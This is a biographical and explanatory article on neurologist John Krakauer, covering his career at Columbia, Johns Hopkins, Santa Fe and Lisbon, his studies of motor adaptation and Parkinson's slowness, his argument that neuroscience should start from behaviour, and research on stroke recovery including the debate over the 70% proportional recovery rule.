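# John Krakauer: Neurologist, Movement Scientist and Commentator on AI

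## Who is John Krakauer, and how did the career unfold?

John W. Krakauer is a neurologist and neuroscientist who studies how people control and learn movements, and how they regain movement after a stroke. He is John C. Malone Professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, with appointments in neurology, neuroscience and rehabilitation medicine. He directs the Centre for Restorative Neurotechnology at the Champalimaud Foundation, which does biomedical research in Lisbon, and is an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico for research on complex systems. In recent years he has also commented on artificial intelligence, particularly large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict text. His contributor page on The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, mentions a book in progress on the nature of intelligence.

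Krakauer, a specialist in arm movements, came to AI through the question of whether scientists who could record every neuron in an animal's brain would then understand what the animal does. He thinks they would first have to work out what the behaviour consists of, and that for some behaviour no account in terms of neurons will ever be satisfying. LLMs raise a similar difficulty, since engineers can inspect every number inside a model and still disagree about whether it understands anything. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, a podcast conversation from 2026, Krakauer moves from the knee-jerk reflex to neuroscientists' loose use of the word "representation" and then to LLMs. His training is in medicine and physiology and includes no computer science, so his standing on AI depends on how well his argument about brains applies to LLMs.

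### The terms of the field

Motor control is how the nervous system plans and carries out movement. To pick up a coffee cup, a person needs a goal and then has to contract the muscles of the shoulder, arm and hand with the right force and timing. Motor learning is the improvement or adjustment of movement through practice. Adaptation, a form of motor learning that recurs throughout Krakauer's work, is the correction of a systematic error. For instance, if a cursor on a screen moves at an angle to the hand that steers it, people's reaches gradually shift until the cursor lands on the target again.

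A stroke occurs when the blood supply to part of the brain fails. In about four out of five cases, a clot blocks a vessel, and in the rest a vessel leaks or bursts. Newman (2014) reported in *John Krakauer's Stroke of Genius*, a National Geographic profile, that the United States has nearly 800,000 strokes a year and that more than half of the survivors live with disabilities. A common one is hemiparesis, which is weakness and loss of control on one side of the body. Each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite side, so a stroke in the left half typically weakens the right arm and leg.

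### Cambridge, Columbia and the first laboratory

Krakauer received a BA from Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1987 and an MA in 1990, which Cambridge awards to its own graduates some years after the BA without further study. He earned his medical degree from Columbia University's College of Physicians and Surgeons in New York in 1992, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *John Krakauer*. He then did an internship in internal medicine at the Johns Hopkins Hospital and returned to Columbia for a neurology residency at the Neurological Institute of New York. He went on to complete two fellowships at Columbia, a research fellowship in motor control and a clinical fellowship in stroke, or neurovascular disease.

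Exact years for the internship, residency and fellowships are hard to find. Most of that training must have taken place between the degree in 1992 and September 1999, when the US National Institutes of Health began funding Krakauer's research in Columbia's neurology department.

Two Columbia scientists advised Krakauer, Eric Kandel and Claude Ghez. Kandel, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2000, had worked out how simple memories change the connections between nerve cells in a sea slug. Ghez ran a laboratory for research on motor control, and Krakauer took up his line of work. The two published on adaptation in 2005 with Maria Felice Ghilardi, who also studied arm movements. Krakauer joined Kandel for two televised round tables in Charlie Rose's series on the brain, one on action in 2009 and one on brain disorders in 2010. Both appear in BLAM Lab's *News Archives*.

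The plan for the 1999 grant is the best record of Krakauer's early research aims. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the award ran until August 2004 and was of a type meant to help clinicians become independent investigators under a mentor's guidance. Krakauer complained that doctors running trials and rehabilitation often measured patients' movement with subjective and poorly validated scales. He proposed to use the precise methods that laboratories used to study healthy people's arm movements, and to relate the results to brain scans. He would apply these methods to stroke, Huntington's disease, and an inherited form of dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions.

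Krakauer's plan emphasized motor learning. He hypothesized that a patient's ability to learn a movement would directly measure their capacity to compensate for the disease or recover from it. He also reported preliminary signs that people who carried the genes for Huntington's disease or dystonia, but had no symptoms, already moved and learned abnormally. If these findings were confirmed, a battery of movement tasks could detect disease earlier than an ordinary examination.

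From 2003 to 2010 Krakauer co-directed Columbia's Motor Performance Laboratory with Pietro Mazzoni, a neurologist with a physics degree and a doctorate in systems neuroscience who had also trained with Ghez. Mazzoni recalls that they studied motor control and motor learning through reaching and pointing, simple movements whose direction, speed and error an experimenter can measure exactly on each trial. Mazzoni's clinical work was on movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and Krakauer's was on stroke. Together they found that adaptation can override a consciously chosen strategy.

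### Johns Hopkins and the BLAM lab

Krakauer moved to Johns Hopkins in 2010 to set up a centre for stroke recovery research. His laboratory there was named BLAM, for Brain, Learning, Animation, and Movement.

The lab most likely dates from Krakauer's arrival in 2010 or shortly afterwards. Its website was up by September 2011, and in *Adrian Haith*, Haith describes working in the lab as a postdoctoral researcher before becoming its co-director in 2014. That change of leadership may be why some online biographies wrongly date the lab to 2014.

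An academic neurology laboratory usually consists of a principal investigator, postdoctoral researchers and students, all with much the same training. At BLAM in 2014, Newman found a robotics engineer, an animator, a software engineer, a mathematician and a computer scientist, with an expert on animal intelligence and the National Aquarium's director of animal programmes as consultants. The hospital was not used to this, and when Krakauer wanted to hire the animator, Kat McNally, he needed two weeks to convince human resources that he did not mean a medical illustrator.

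Members of Krakauer's lab tracked patients' recovery with brain scans, brain stimulation and clinical scales. They used mice to study how training and drugs such as antidepressants interact with spontaneous recovery after a stroke. They also used video games to track how people who had been in a coma after a head injury regained the ability to multitask. Krakauer also kept up clinical work, and in 2014 was still taking charge of a stroke ward four to six times a year.

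Much of the theory came from collaborations within Hopkins. Haith, who had studied mathematics and machine learning, builds and tests theories of how the brain makes decisions and controls the body. Reza Shadmehr worked with Krakauer on error correction in adaptation, and in 2022 the two of them, Haith and others published a study of how separate learning systems compete when a person corrects a movement. Amy Bastian and Pablo Celnik worked with Krakauer on the arm after stroke. In another 2022 study, they distinguished the loss of dexterity in reaching from abnormal synergies, in which muscles contract together although the patient wants to move only some of them. Steven Zeiler, a stroke neurologist, studied how movement recovers after a second stroke.

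Krakauer's manner has divided colleagues. Justin McArthur, then head of neurology at Hopkins, told Newman that Krakauer was "not afraid to challenge thinking and ruffle feathers". Responding to Krakauer's description of current stroke rehabilitation as medieval, Carolee Winstein, a professor of physical therapy at the University of Southern California, called him a trailblazer who sometimes exaggerates, partly to get people's attention. Her remark is relevant to his later pronouncements too, since he tends to put a position in its most quotable form.

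### KATA

The lab's best-known offshoot is KATA, a design studio at Hopkins named after a Japanese word for practised movement. In *Virtual Dolphin on a Mission*, Berlin (2014) traces the studio to a meeting in spring 2011 between Krakauer and Omar Ahmad, a Hopkins computer scientist.

Krakauer had been looking for new experimental tasks. He wondered where thinking stops and movement begins, had come to believe that the two are inseparable, and wanted to study the kind of movement people love to perform and watch. Video games seemed promising, but in the games he had seen, players did not directly control a character's body and make it move realistically. Ahmad, who had once worked with Disney, had come to the same problem through animation. He thought most game characters looked dead because their animation was a stitched-together flipbook with no real physics. He had helped make a game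 about a bird modelled on biomechanics, and players sent angry letters when the bird died.

Krakauer suggested that players control the animal instead of interacting with it, and the group chose a dolphin. Promit Roy, a software engineer, wrote a physics engine that made that control possible, McNally drew the dolphin, and Kevin Olds handled the robotics. Diana Reiss, a friend of Krakauer's and a psychologist at Hunter College who studies animal cognition, advised them on how dolphins behave. She also introduced them to the National Aquarium in Baltimore, where Ahmad and McNally spent long hours watching three dolphins. Krakauer and colleagues later tested the game as a therapy for stroke.

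KATA's guiding idea, according to BLAM Lab's *John W. Krakauer*, is that people enjoy watching an animal move according to real physics, and enjoy it far more when their own movements control the animal. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes KATA as a studio that places artists, engineers, designers and programmers on the wards and in the clinics, where they adapt the technology to individual patients.

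Several companies grew out of this work. Krakauer co-founded Max and Haley, which sold dolphin games for phones and tablets. He told Kim (2021), in *Planning, knowledge, and motor skill*, that he and his colleagues spun out another start-up, MSquare Health, to turn KATA's insights into a commercial product. He also co-founded Neuro Motor Innovations, which the neurotechnology company MindMaze bought in 2018, and Live Science's *John Krakauer* lists him as MindMaze's chief medical director. Krakauer has thus had a business interest in a treatment he helped invent and test. This is common in medical technology, but it is a reason to give his enthusiasm for the game less weight than the trial results.

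### Santa Fe and the other Krakauer

By the time KATA was under way, Krakauer had begun to write for readers outside neurology. In 2013 he and the philosopher Jason Stanley argued in the New York Times that athletic skill depends on knowledge, contrary to the common view that the body performs skills without thinking. In a 2017 paper he criticised neuroscience for studying neurons before it had properly described behaviour.

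The Santa Fe Institute appointed Krakauer to its external faculty in 2019. External professors keep their posts at their home universities. *SFI welcomes 11 new external researchers* also lists the physicist Sean Carroll and the network scientist Danielle Bassett. The Institute has no departments, and Krakauer said on The Jim Rutt Show that it is "essentially allergic" to the idea that everything can be explained through its component parts. He had argued against that idea in the case of the brain before he joined, so the appointment brought him like-minded colleagues more than it changed his views. It also led to work on AI. He said on the same podcast that he was writing a paper on LLMs with a team who had all met at Santa Fe, and mentioned going over some of the data with Raphaël Millière, a philosopher who works on AI.

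The Institute's president is Krakauer's brother, David Krakauer, and the two are easily confused. David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist who studied biology and computer science in London and took a doctorate at Oxford in 1995, according to InterPlanetary Festival's *David Krakauer*. He has no part in the stroke research. He wrote with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether LLMs understand language, so "Mitchell and Krakauer" on that subject refers to him. The brothers also work together. They gave a joint interview to *Current Biology* in 2017, had begun studies of long-term skill learning by 2021, and later wrote with Mitchell on LLMs and emergence, the appearance of organisation that can be described using larger-scale variables.

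### Lisbon

Before the directorship, Krakauer had been a visiting scientist at the Champalimaud Foundation since 2014, according to the foundation's *Cognitive-Motor Interface*, and had worked with the neuroscientists Rui Costa and Noam Shemesh. He also studied reaching and grasping in rodents with Joe Paton, Megan Carey and Daniel Nunes, to see how three parts of the brain involved in movement interact: the motor cortex, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum.

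The date Krakauer became director of the Centre for Restorative Neurotechnology is less clear. At the end of September 2025, Champalimaud Foundation (2025) introduced him with only his Hopkins and Santa Fe titles. A week later, the foundation reported that Juan Álvaro Gallego, a researcher from Imperial College London, had joined the new Centre. That October, Krakauer and Paton presented the Centre at NCAS, a symposium on neurocybernetics. He was evidently one of the Centre's public leaders by the autumn of 2025. The foundation's website named him as director by April 2026, before the Santa Fe Institute announced the appointment on 10 July.

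The Centre has three parts: a research programme on the neuroscience of disease, a "Neurotechnology Warehouse" that invents and develops devices and software, and a clinic called the Digital Neurotherapeutics Centre (Champalimaud Foundation, *Centre for Restorative Neurotechnology*). Krakauer directs the research programme and runs the Warehouse with Paton. The psychiatrist Albino Oliveira-Maia heads the clinic, which opened in May 2026. That month, the foundation named Krakauer and Paton co-directors of the newly formed Champalimaud Institute for Brain Research and Repair, which combines these three parts with the foundation's existing programme in basic neuroscience (Champalimaud Foundation, 2026).

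Krakauer justifies this work by arguing that drugs alone will not solve neurological and psychiatric illness. He pointed out at the clinic's opening that no pill helps people recover from a stroke, and he called the benefits of the latest antibody treatments for Alzheimer's disease close to trivial. In Lisbon he is pursuing an alternative called "software as medicine," which uses games and immersive environments to deliver intensive training. His colleagues at the Warehouse are now building some of these with generative AI.

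## What has Krakauer shown about movement, and why study behaviour before neurons?

In many of Krakauer's experiments on adaptation, healthy people move a cursor whose path a computer rotates by a fixed angle. The first errors are about as large as the rotation, and they shrink over the next few dozen movements. When the experimenter switches the rotation off, people miss in the opposite direction for a while, an error researchers call an aftereffect. People could drop a deliberate correction at once, so an aftereffect is a sign that the correction has become automatic.

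People who know about the rotation could also aim somewhere else. Researchers had sometimes used such strategies to explain odd results, assuming that a conscious strategy could replace adaptation. Krakauer and his Columbia colleague Pietro Mazzoni tested that assumption.

### A conscious strategy that stops working

In 2006, Mazzoni and Krakauer's *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* reported an experiment with 18 right-handed people, randomly assigned to two groups. Each person sat with one forearm in a splint and the hand taped into a fist, and steered a cursor by bending the wrist. Eight targets were spaced 45° apart in a ring around the starting point, and moving the knuckle of the index finger 2.2 cm brought the cursor to any of them.

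After some normal practice, the first group made two movements with the cursor rotated 45° counterclockwise, and missed by about 45°. The experimenters then explained the rotation and told them to cancel it by aiming at the next target clockwise, so that the rotation would carry the cursor back to the proper one. Errors immediately fell to almost zero, without the gradual improvement typical of adaptation.

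Then people got worse. They kept aiming at the neighbouring target as instructed, but the cursor drifted from the proper target towards the neighbour. To see why, suppose the proper target is at 0° and its neighbour is at 45° clockwise. A person aims at 45°, the hand goes to 45°, and the cursor lands on 0°, as intended. But the cursor has landed 45° away from where the person aimed. If adaptation corrects that gap, it will push the hand further clockwise, say to 60°, and the cursor will land at 15° and miss.

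Mazzoni and Krakauer described this using two internal models, which are hypothetical processes in the nervous system. An inverse model turns a desired path into commands to the muscles, and a forward model predicts the path those commands will produce. They proposed that a mismatch between the predicted and actual paths drives adaptation, even when the mismatch is deliberate.

Several checks supported this reading. When the experimenters told the first group to drop the strategy and aim at the proper target, with the rotation still on, they missed by 19° on average instead of 45°, so they had already learned part of the rotation. With the rotation off, their aftereffects averaged 14.4°, close to the 16.5° in the second group, which had adapted without any strategy. People who aimed at the neighbour with no rotation at all could stop within one movement and showed no aftereffect, so the strategy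 alone could not have caused the first group's aftereffect. In interviews, everyone in the first group said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none had noticed what was happening at the neighbouring target.

The strategy did not significantly slow adaptation over the first 24 movements either. But by the end, the strategy group had learned 42.3% of the rotation, compared with 70.0% in the other group. Mazzoni and Krakauer suspected that people had become uneasy about their growing errors and begun to try other strategies.

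The paper's central finding has held up, but its conclusion that people learn rotations "purely implicitly", meaning without conscious strategy, has not. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011), a follow-up with 30 participants, confirmed that unconscious learning can override a strategy, and also found that people can restore their accuracy by changing the strategy. In 2014 Krakauer and two colleagues concluded that even people who receive no instructions combine deliberate re-aiming with unconscious adaptation. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* (2022), by Krakauer, Reza Shadmehr, Adrian Haith and others, moved further from the original account by proposing that both processes respond to the same errors, so a strategy that removes much of the error leaves less to drive adaptation.

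Unconscious adaptation does not fully correct people's movements even if they practise for longer. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, trained people for five consecutive days and found that it still levelled off. Researchers also disagree about what drives this adaptation. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* emphasises where people feel their hand to be, whereas Mazzoni and Krakauer had emphasised the predicted path of the cursor.

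### Why relearning is faster

People who have adapted to a rotation and then returned to normal usually adapt faster the second time. This effect, called savings, is hard to explain if adaptation only updates a forward model, because the model should return to its original state when the person's movements do. In 2011 Vincent Huang, Haith, Mazzoni and Krakauer proposed that people also remember successful actions. A movement that repeatedly hits the target becomes linked with success, and the person retrieves it more quickly when the same rotation returns. *Different mechanisms contributing to savings and anterograde interference are impaired* describes the resulting theory as combining a fast process that updates the internal model with a slower process that doesn't update it and has longer-lasting effects.

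Herzfeld, Vaswani, Shadmehr and colleagues proposed instead that the brain remembers past errors and learns more readily from errors it has met before. *Savings for visuomotor adaptation require prior history of error* tested the two ideas against each other by separately varying whether people had experienced similar errors and whether they had repeated the action that would remove them. The result favoured the memory for errors. Other experimenters attribute savings entirely to deliberate re-aiming. The question was still open in May 2026, when Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues, in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, called the mechanisms unclear and investigated them using neural networks that control a simulated arm. The 2011 paper helped to show that a seemingly simple task draws on several kinds of learning, but its account of savings is one of several competing explanations.

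### Do people with Parkinson's disease move slowly to stay accurate?

Slowness of movement, or bradykinesia, is one of the main signs of Parkinson's disease. One explanation was that patients slow down to stay accurate, since fast movements are usually less accurate. In "Why Don't We Move Faster?" (2007), Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer tested this against the alternative that patients are unconsciously reluctant to make the effort a fast movement takes.

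Seven patients and seven people of similar age without the disease reached for targets 6, 12 or 16 cm away. In each condition they had to make 20 movements within a set range of speeds, with as many attempts as they needed. The patients were as accurate as the others when they moved at the same speed, which suggests that they were not slowing down to stay accurate. But they needed more attempts to make the 20 movements, and the difference grew as the task demanded more acceleration, and therefore more effort. *Moving, fast and slow*, a review of research on bradykinesia, notes that the patients could move at much the same range of speeds as healthy people but were more likely to use the lower ones.

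Krakauer told the podcast host Jim Rutt, in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that patients move more slowly "because they want to move more slowly". The 2007 paper made a narrower claim, that this choice is made outside awareness and is specific to movement. If the patients had been generally apathetic, they would have needed extra attempts in the easy conditions too, but they had little trouble with those.

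Seven patients is a small sample for a finding of no difference in accuracy. The researchers calculated that they had a good chance of detecting a loss of accuracy as large as the average difference between their task conditions, so they could have missed a smaller one. Some earlier studies had found that patients did become less accurate when they moved fast. Mazzoni and colleagues pointed out that those patients were more severely ill and had to move on a signal, whereas their own could start when ready.

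Later work supports the claim that patients can move faster than they usually do. In *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed*, patients threatened with a mild electric shock sped up by 8–9%. Healthy people sped up by 13–15%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because healthy people also sped up, the result does not show that reluctance causes the disease's slowness. *Motivational modulation of bradykinesia in Parkinson's disease off and on dopaminergic medication* concluded that dopamine, the chemical messenger that patients lack, also appears necessary for executing movements well and for overcoming the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Reluctance to spend effort is therefore probably part of the explanation. *The Effect of Motivation on Movement* (Shiner, Seymour and colleagues, 2012) had similarly suggested that the slowness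 may reflect "in part" a deficit of motivation.

### The argument for starting with behaviour

Ten years after the Parkinson's study, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) used it as an example of how neuroscience should proceed. Doctors already knew that the death of dopamine-producing cells causes bradykinesia and that medication partly reverses it, but this did not explain why a shortage of dopamine should make someone slow. The experiment with patients suggested that the shortage distorts how they weigh effort against accuracy. Other researchers then designed a similar task for mice, found cells deep in the brain whose activity tracked the vigour of movement, and reduced that vigour by suppressing the cells. They could interpret those cells because the work on patients had already given them the idea of vigour.

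The paper argues against reductionism, here the view that neurons and their connections will eventually explain every behaviour. Neuroscientists can now switch chosen neurons on and off with light and map every connection in a small brain. Krakauer and colleagues accept that such methods establish causes, but deny that knowing what causes a behaviour amounts to understanding how an animal does it. They recommend working from the behaviour to the neurons instead.

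The first task is to define a behaviour that the animal performs in its own life. A rodent runs from a hawk that dives at it but ignores a bird of similar size that flies straight over. An arbitrary laboratory stimulus may also provoke a response, but that response may play no part in the animal's survival. Research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field, shows how a poor choice of stimulus can leave part of the system unnoticed. For years experimenters applied distortions across the whole fish, but the fish treats such distortions as signals from other fish. Researchers discovered a separate filtering system in the hindbrain only after they had tracked fish catching prey and begun to apply small local distortions like those that prey produce.

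The next step is the algorithm, the procedure the animal uses to solve its problem. Krakauer and colleagues borrow from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and described three levels for understanding a system such as the brain. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why it needs solving. The algorithmic level is the set of rules that solve it. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the rules. For a bird, the three levels are flying, flapping and feathers. Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

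Hearing is a better illustration because researchers have worked it out at all three levels. In the dark, a barn owl has to tell whether a sound comes from the left or the right. The sound reaches the nearer ear first, and in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could use this time difference. In his model, signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a row of detectors, each responding only when both signals arrive together. A sound from the left therefore activates a different detector from a sound on the right, and the active detector's position in the row represents the time difference. Researchers later looked for delays and detectors of this kind in the owl's brain and largely confirmed the model. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised what the circuit does without Jeffress's idea.

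The example also shows what studying neurons can add. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and different circuits, which nobody could have established from the problem alone. Krakauer told Rutt that neural data can be used to decide between two algorithms that would both work. The 2017 paper argues for starting with behaviour, but it also describes a loop in which findings about neurons help refine the theory of the behaviour.

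Krakauer's own field gives another reason to begin with behaviour. Before he developed his three levels, Marr thought researchers could work out how people learn from movement errors by examining the circuits of the cerebellum. That research has made considerable progress. But in an adaptation experiment people combine error correction, learning from reward, and conscious strategies, and the result can look like error correction alone. Researchers needed behavioural experiments to separate them. The 2006 study illustrates both the method and its risks, because Mazzoni and Krakauer used behaviour to isolate an unconscious process and then attributed too much of the learning to it.

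### "Underlies", mirror neurons and a microprocessor

Krakauer and colleagues also object to neuroscientists' habit of writing that a circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" a behaviour. They call these filler verbs. If an experiment found that activity in the circuit accompanies the behaviour, or that silencing the circuit abolishes it, the verb only repeats the finding while making it sound like an explanation. "Underlies" is often harmless shorthand, but readers can check whether the sentence describes any of the steps between the circuit and the behaviour.

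A related error is to credit a part with what only the whole can do, which philosophers call the mereological fallacy. If a doctor pricks the foot of a patient with a severed spinal cord, the foot pulls back, but the patient feels no pain and nobody would claim that the foot does. Krakauer and colleagues think neuroscientists made this mistake about mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do so. Many researchers inferred that the cells understand the other's intention. But the experiments had not tested whether the monkey understood anything, so this was an interpretation rather than a result. Krakauer has sometimes used such language himself. In 2006, he and Mazzoni wrote of a conflict "intolerable to the motor system", and ended by advising sports coaches that "the brain has a mind of its own".

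Their most vivid evidence is a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording took a detailed simulation of the microprocessor from an old games machine and treated it as a brain, with three video games as its behaviours. They disabled transistors one at a time to see which games would no longer start, measured what individual transistors responded to, and looked for patterns in their combined activity. Engineers know exactly how such a chip works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and executes it. None of the neuroscientific methods came close to recovering that scheme.

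Krakauer and colleagues take this to show that one can record from a system and intervene in it at will and still not understand it. They add that better data would not have helped, because the study had no hypothesis about what the chip was doing. The "behaviour" it examined was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. They suggest that an engineer would start from the game, noting how objects move, how the score changes and how the machine responds to the joystick, and then ask how the chip meets those requirements. This is plausible, but Jonas and Kording showed only that one approach failed on one machine. They did not test how far the engineer's approach would get.

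### The reply from the circuits

Some critics found little to disagree with. Parada and Rossi (2018), in *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?*, observed that a sceptic might call many of the ideas old, though not all brain scientists put them into practice. The paper itself cites similar complaints from 1980. Not all reductionists hold the view Krakauer opposes. *Neurobiological reduction* distinguishes a trivial doctrine, on which neurons implement the mind but psychology keeps its own explanations, from the radical doctrine he rejects, on which the properties of neurons explain psychology.

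The most serious challenge to starting with behaviour comes from Buzsáki (2020). In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, he argues that neuroscientists inherited terms such as "memory" from everyday psychology and then looked for a place in the brain that corresponds to each. The brain may not divide up along those lines, and if it does not, a researcher who begins by carefully defining a behaviour will look for the wrong thing. Buzsáki would start with the brain and base the categories on how it works. David Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors in 2017, replied with Adolfi in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020). They call Buzsáki too pessimistic about relating psychology to the brain and reject a research programme that starts with the brain.

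Buzsáki's objection is weaker against research on reaching than against research on memory or understanding, because an experimenter can measure the direction, speed and error of a reach without using concepts from everyday psychology. Even "natural behaviour" is hard to define. Froemke (2026) argues in *But What Behavior?* that rodents and humans adapt to so many environments that they may have no native habitat to define it by, and proposes measuring whether a sequence of actions helps the animal to survive and reproduce.

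Biologists have long had a complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, showing every nerve cell and connection, and they now have one for the fruit fly. Krakauer and colleagues point out that no one has been able to work out from the worm's map how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Defenders of the maps reply that a recurring pattern of connections can itself suggest what a circuit does, so the hypothesis need not come from behaviour. When Krakauer described this argument to Rutt, he said, "Maybe. I'm not fully convinced." He compared a wiring map to a Rube Goldberg machine, which performs a simple task through an absurdly long chain of steps and is much easier to follow for someone who knows what it is supposed to do.

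He does not want researchers to stop making the maps. He regards them as a reference library where a scientist with a specific hypothesis about a behaviour can look up which cells and connections might produce it. The barn owl suits this approach well. Savings is a harder case because, after fifteen years of behavioural experiments, researchers still disagree about which memory is responsible for it, and some have begun to look for the answer in the brain. *Savings in visuomotor learning are associated with connectivity changes* (2025) presents the memory of successful actions and the memory of errors as possible explanations, then examines how connections between brain regions change as people learn.

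## What has Krakauer's work shown about recovery after stroke?

Krakauer set out his views on stroke most fully in *Broken Movement* (2017), written with S. Thomas Carmichael, a neurologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies brain repair. They asked why people recover so poorly from hemiparesis when animals with similar injuries can recover well. They concluded that patients get too little training, often too late, and that much of it has the wrong goal.

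A patient who cannot straighten the elbow may still reach a cup by leaning forward. Krakauer and Carmichael call this compensation and distinguish it from true recovery, in which the arm moves as it did before the stroke. They also argue that a stroke briefly makes the brain more responsive to training. Krakauer, Steven Zeiler and others had tested this in mice. Mice that began training late after a stroke recovered incompletely. When the researchers caused a second stroke nearby and retrained them at once, the mice recovered from both strokes.

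*A road map for transforming stroke recovery* (Ward, 2018) is a review of the book in the journal *Brain*. Ward, a neurologist at University College London, wrote that the book left him optimistic, even though it opens with the blunt statement that almost no existing treatment for hemiparesis has much effect. He noted that the authors ask, with bemusement, why researchers keep investing in robots and video games despite weak evidence, but offer no explanation. Krakauer was testing a video game himself at the time. Ward was a sympathetic reader because he also works on intensive arm rehabilitation.

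According to Ward, one of the beliefs the book attacks is that patients recover from hemiparesis through motor learning. Krakauer had himself linked recovery to learning in his 1999 grant plan, but by 2017 he thought most early recovery came from biological repair and learning mainly helped patients compensate.

### Why weakness, clumsiness, spasticity and unwanted movements occur together

The corticospinal tract carries commands from the cortex to the spinal cord, and people need it especially to move their fingers one at a time. When a stroke destroys many of its fibres, the nerve cells that drive the muscles receive too little input, so the arm is weak. The patient also loses dexterity. Neurologists call these losses of ability negative signs.

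Positive signs are abnormal features that appear after a stroke. One is spasticity, in which a muscle resists being stretched, and resists more the faster the stretch. Another is the abnormal synergy. In the most common pattern, which *Extent of damage to descending output from cortex* (2026) describes, a patient who lifts the arm out to the side also involuntarily bends the elbow, wrist and fingers, which makes it hard to reach for something and open the hand.

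The usual explanation for the positive signs involves the reticulospinal tract, a pathway from the brainstem that often survives a stroke. It helps control posture and large movements, and activates muscles in groups. Patients who have lost corticospinal fibres rely on it more. Many strokes also damage the fibres through which the cortex restrains the brainstem, which can leave spinal reflexes overactive. The symptoms therefore tend to occur together, but in varying proportions. *Mitochondrial–neuroimmune interfaces in post-stroke spasticity*, a 2026 review, notes that some patients with severe corticospinal damage are very weak but not very spastic.

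It was unclear whether the reticulospinal tract becomes stronger after a stroke or only matters more because the corticospinal tract is weaker. Krakauer co-authored a study of this question, *The Strength of the Corticospinal Tract Not the Reticulospinal Tract* (Hammerbeck, Tyson and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used magnetic pulses over each side of the brain to estimate how well the two pathways reached the weak arm in 38 patients. Between 3 and 12 weeks after the stroke, patients' strength and synergies were related to the corticospinal connection, and the researchers found no sign that a stronger reticulospinal connection contributed. Their measure of the reticulospinal tract was indirect, and other studies do find that the tract strengthens in patients whose strokes happened long ago.

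Later measurements of the hand fit the idea of two pathways. In *Enhancing spontaneous recovery after stroke*, also co-authored by Krakauer, Byblow, Shanks and colleagues (2026) had patients squeeze a device with carefully varied force. Six months after the stroke, the patients controlled a whole-hand grasp about as well with the affected hand as with the other, but a pinch between thumb and finger, which relies more on the corticospinal tract, was still worse.

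### The 70% rule

In 2008 Shyam Prabhakaran, Krakauer and colleagues reported on 41 patients with strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel. They measured each patient's Fugl-Meyer score, which rates the arm's impairment from 0 to 66 (no measured impairment), within about three days of the stroke and again three or six months later. The first score, together with age, the size of the damage and other clinical factors, explained 47% of the variation in recovery. But some of the most severely impaired patients hardly recovered. Without them, the same factors explained 89% of the variation, and the remaining patients regained about 70% of what they had lost.

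This became known as the proportional recovery rule:

predicted gain = 0.7 × (66 − first score)

A patient who first scores 36 has 30 points to regain. The rule predicts a gain of about 21 points, to a final score near 57. A patient who first scores 6 should gain 42 points and reach 48, but could also be one of those who barely improve, and doctors can't tell which from the first score. Doctors can make a better guess by applying a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex. If a muscle in the weak arm responds, some of the corticospinal tract still works and the patient has a much better chance of recovering.

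The rule appeared to hold in different countries, at different ages and with different amounts of therapy. If so, ordinary therapy was doing little to reduce impairment, and most of the improvement in the first months would have happened without it. This was among the strongest evidence for Krakauer and Carmichael's complaint about rehabilitation. The rule also set a standard for new treatments, which would need to restore more than 70%.

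In *Recovery after stroke* (2019), Thomas Hope and colleagues challenged the evidence. By then, five studies since 2015 had reported consistent results in more than 500 patients, and many studies claimed that first scores predicted 80–90% or more of the variation in recovery. Hope and colleagues thought mathematical coupling inflated these percentages. Recovery is the final score minus the first score, so a correlation between recovery and the first score uses the first score twice.

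Suppose that final scores had nothing to do with first scores. Patients who started low would still tend to show large gains, and patients who started high would show small ones. The correlation between first score and gain would be

r = −1 / √(1 + k²)

where k is the spread (standard deviation) of the final scores divided by the spread of the first scores. If the spreads are equal, r is −0.71, and the first score seems to explain half of the variation in recovery. If the final scores are half as spread out, r is −0.89 and the first score seems to explain 80%, although it says nothing about where any patient will end up. The Fugl-Meyer scale makes this worse through a ceiling effect. Nobody can score above 66, so patients who recover well bunch together near the top and the spread of final scores shrinks.

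Krakauer co-wrote a reply, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022). He and his colleagues accepted that correlating first scores with change can mislead, and used methods designed to avoid the problem. Across several sets of patients, they still found a relationship between first score and recovery, and the rule fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The rule also predicts a narrow spread of final scores. If every patient regained exactly 70% of the loss, the differences between them would shrink to 30% of their original size. Neither a high correlation nor a narrow spread is therefore enough to show whether the rule is true.

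Chong, Wang and Stinear reviewed both objections in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* (2023) and judged the rule valid but less remarkable than researchers first thought, since early scores commonly predict later ones in medicine. In 2026, Byblow and colleagues found the 70% figure again. They pooled data from 108 patients and used a clustering method to separate the 94 who had recovered from the 14 who had not. Those 94 regained an average of 70% of what they had initially lost, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

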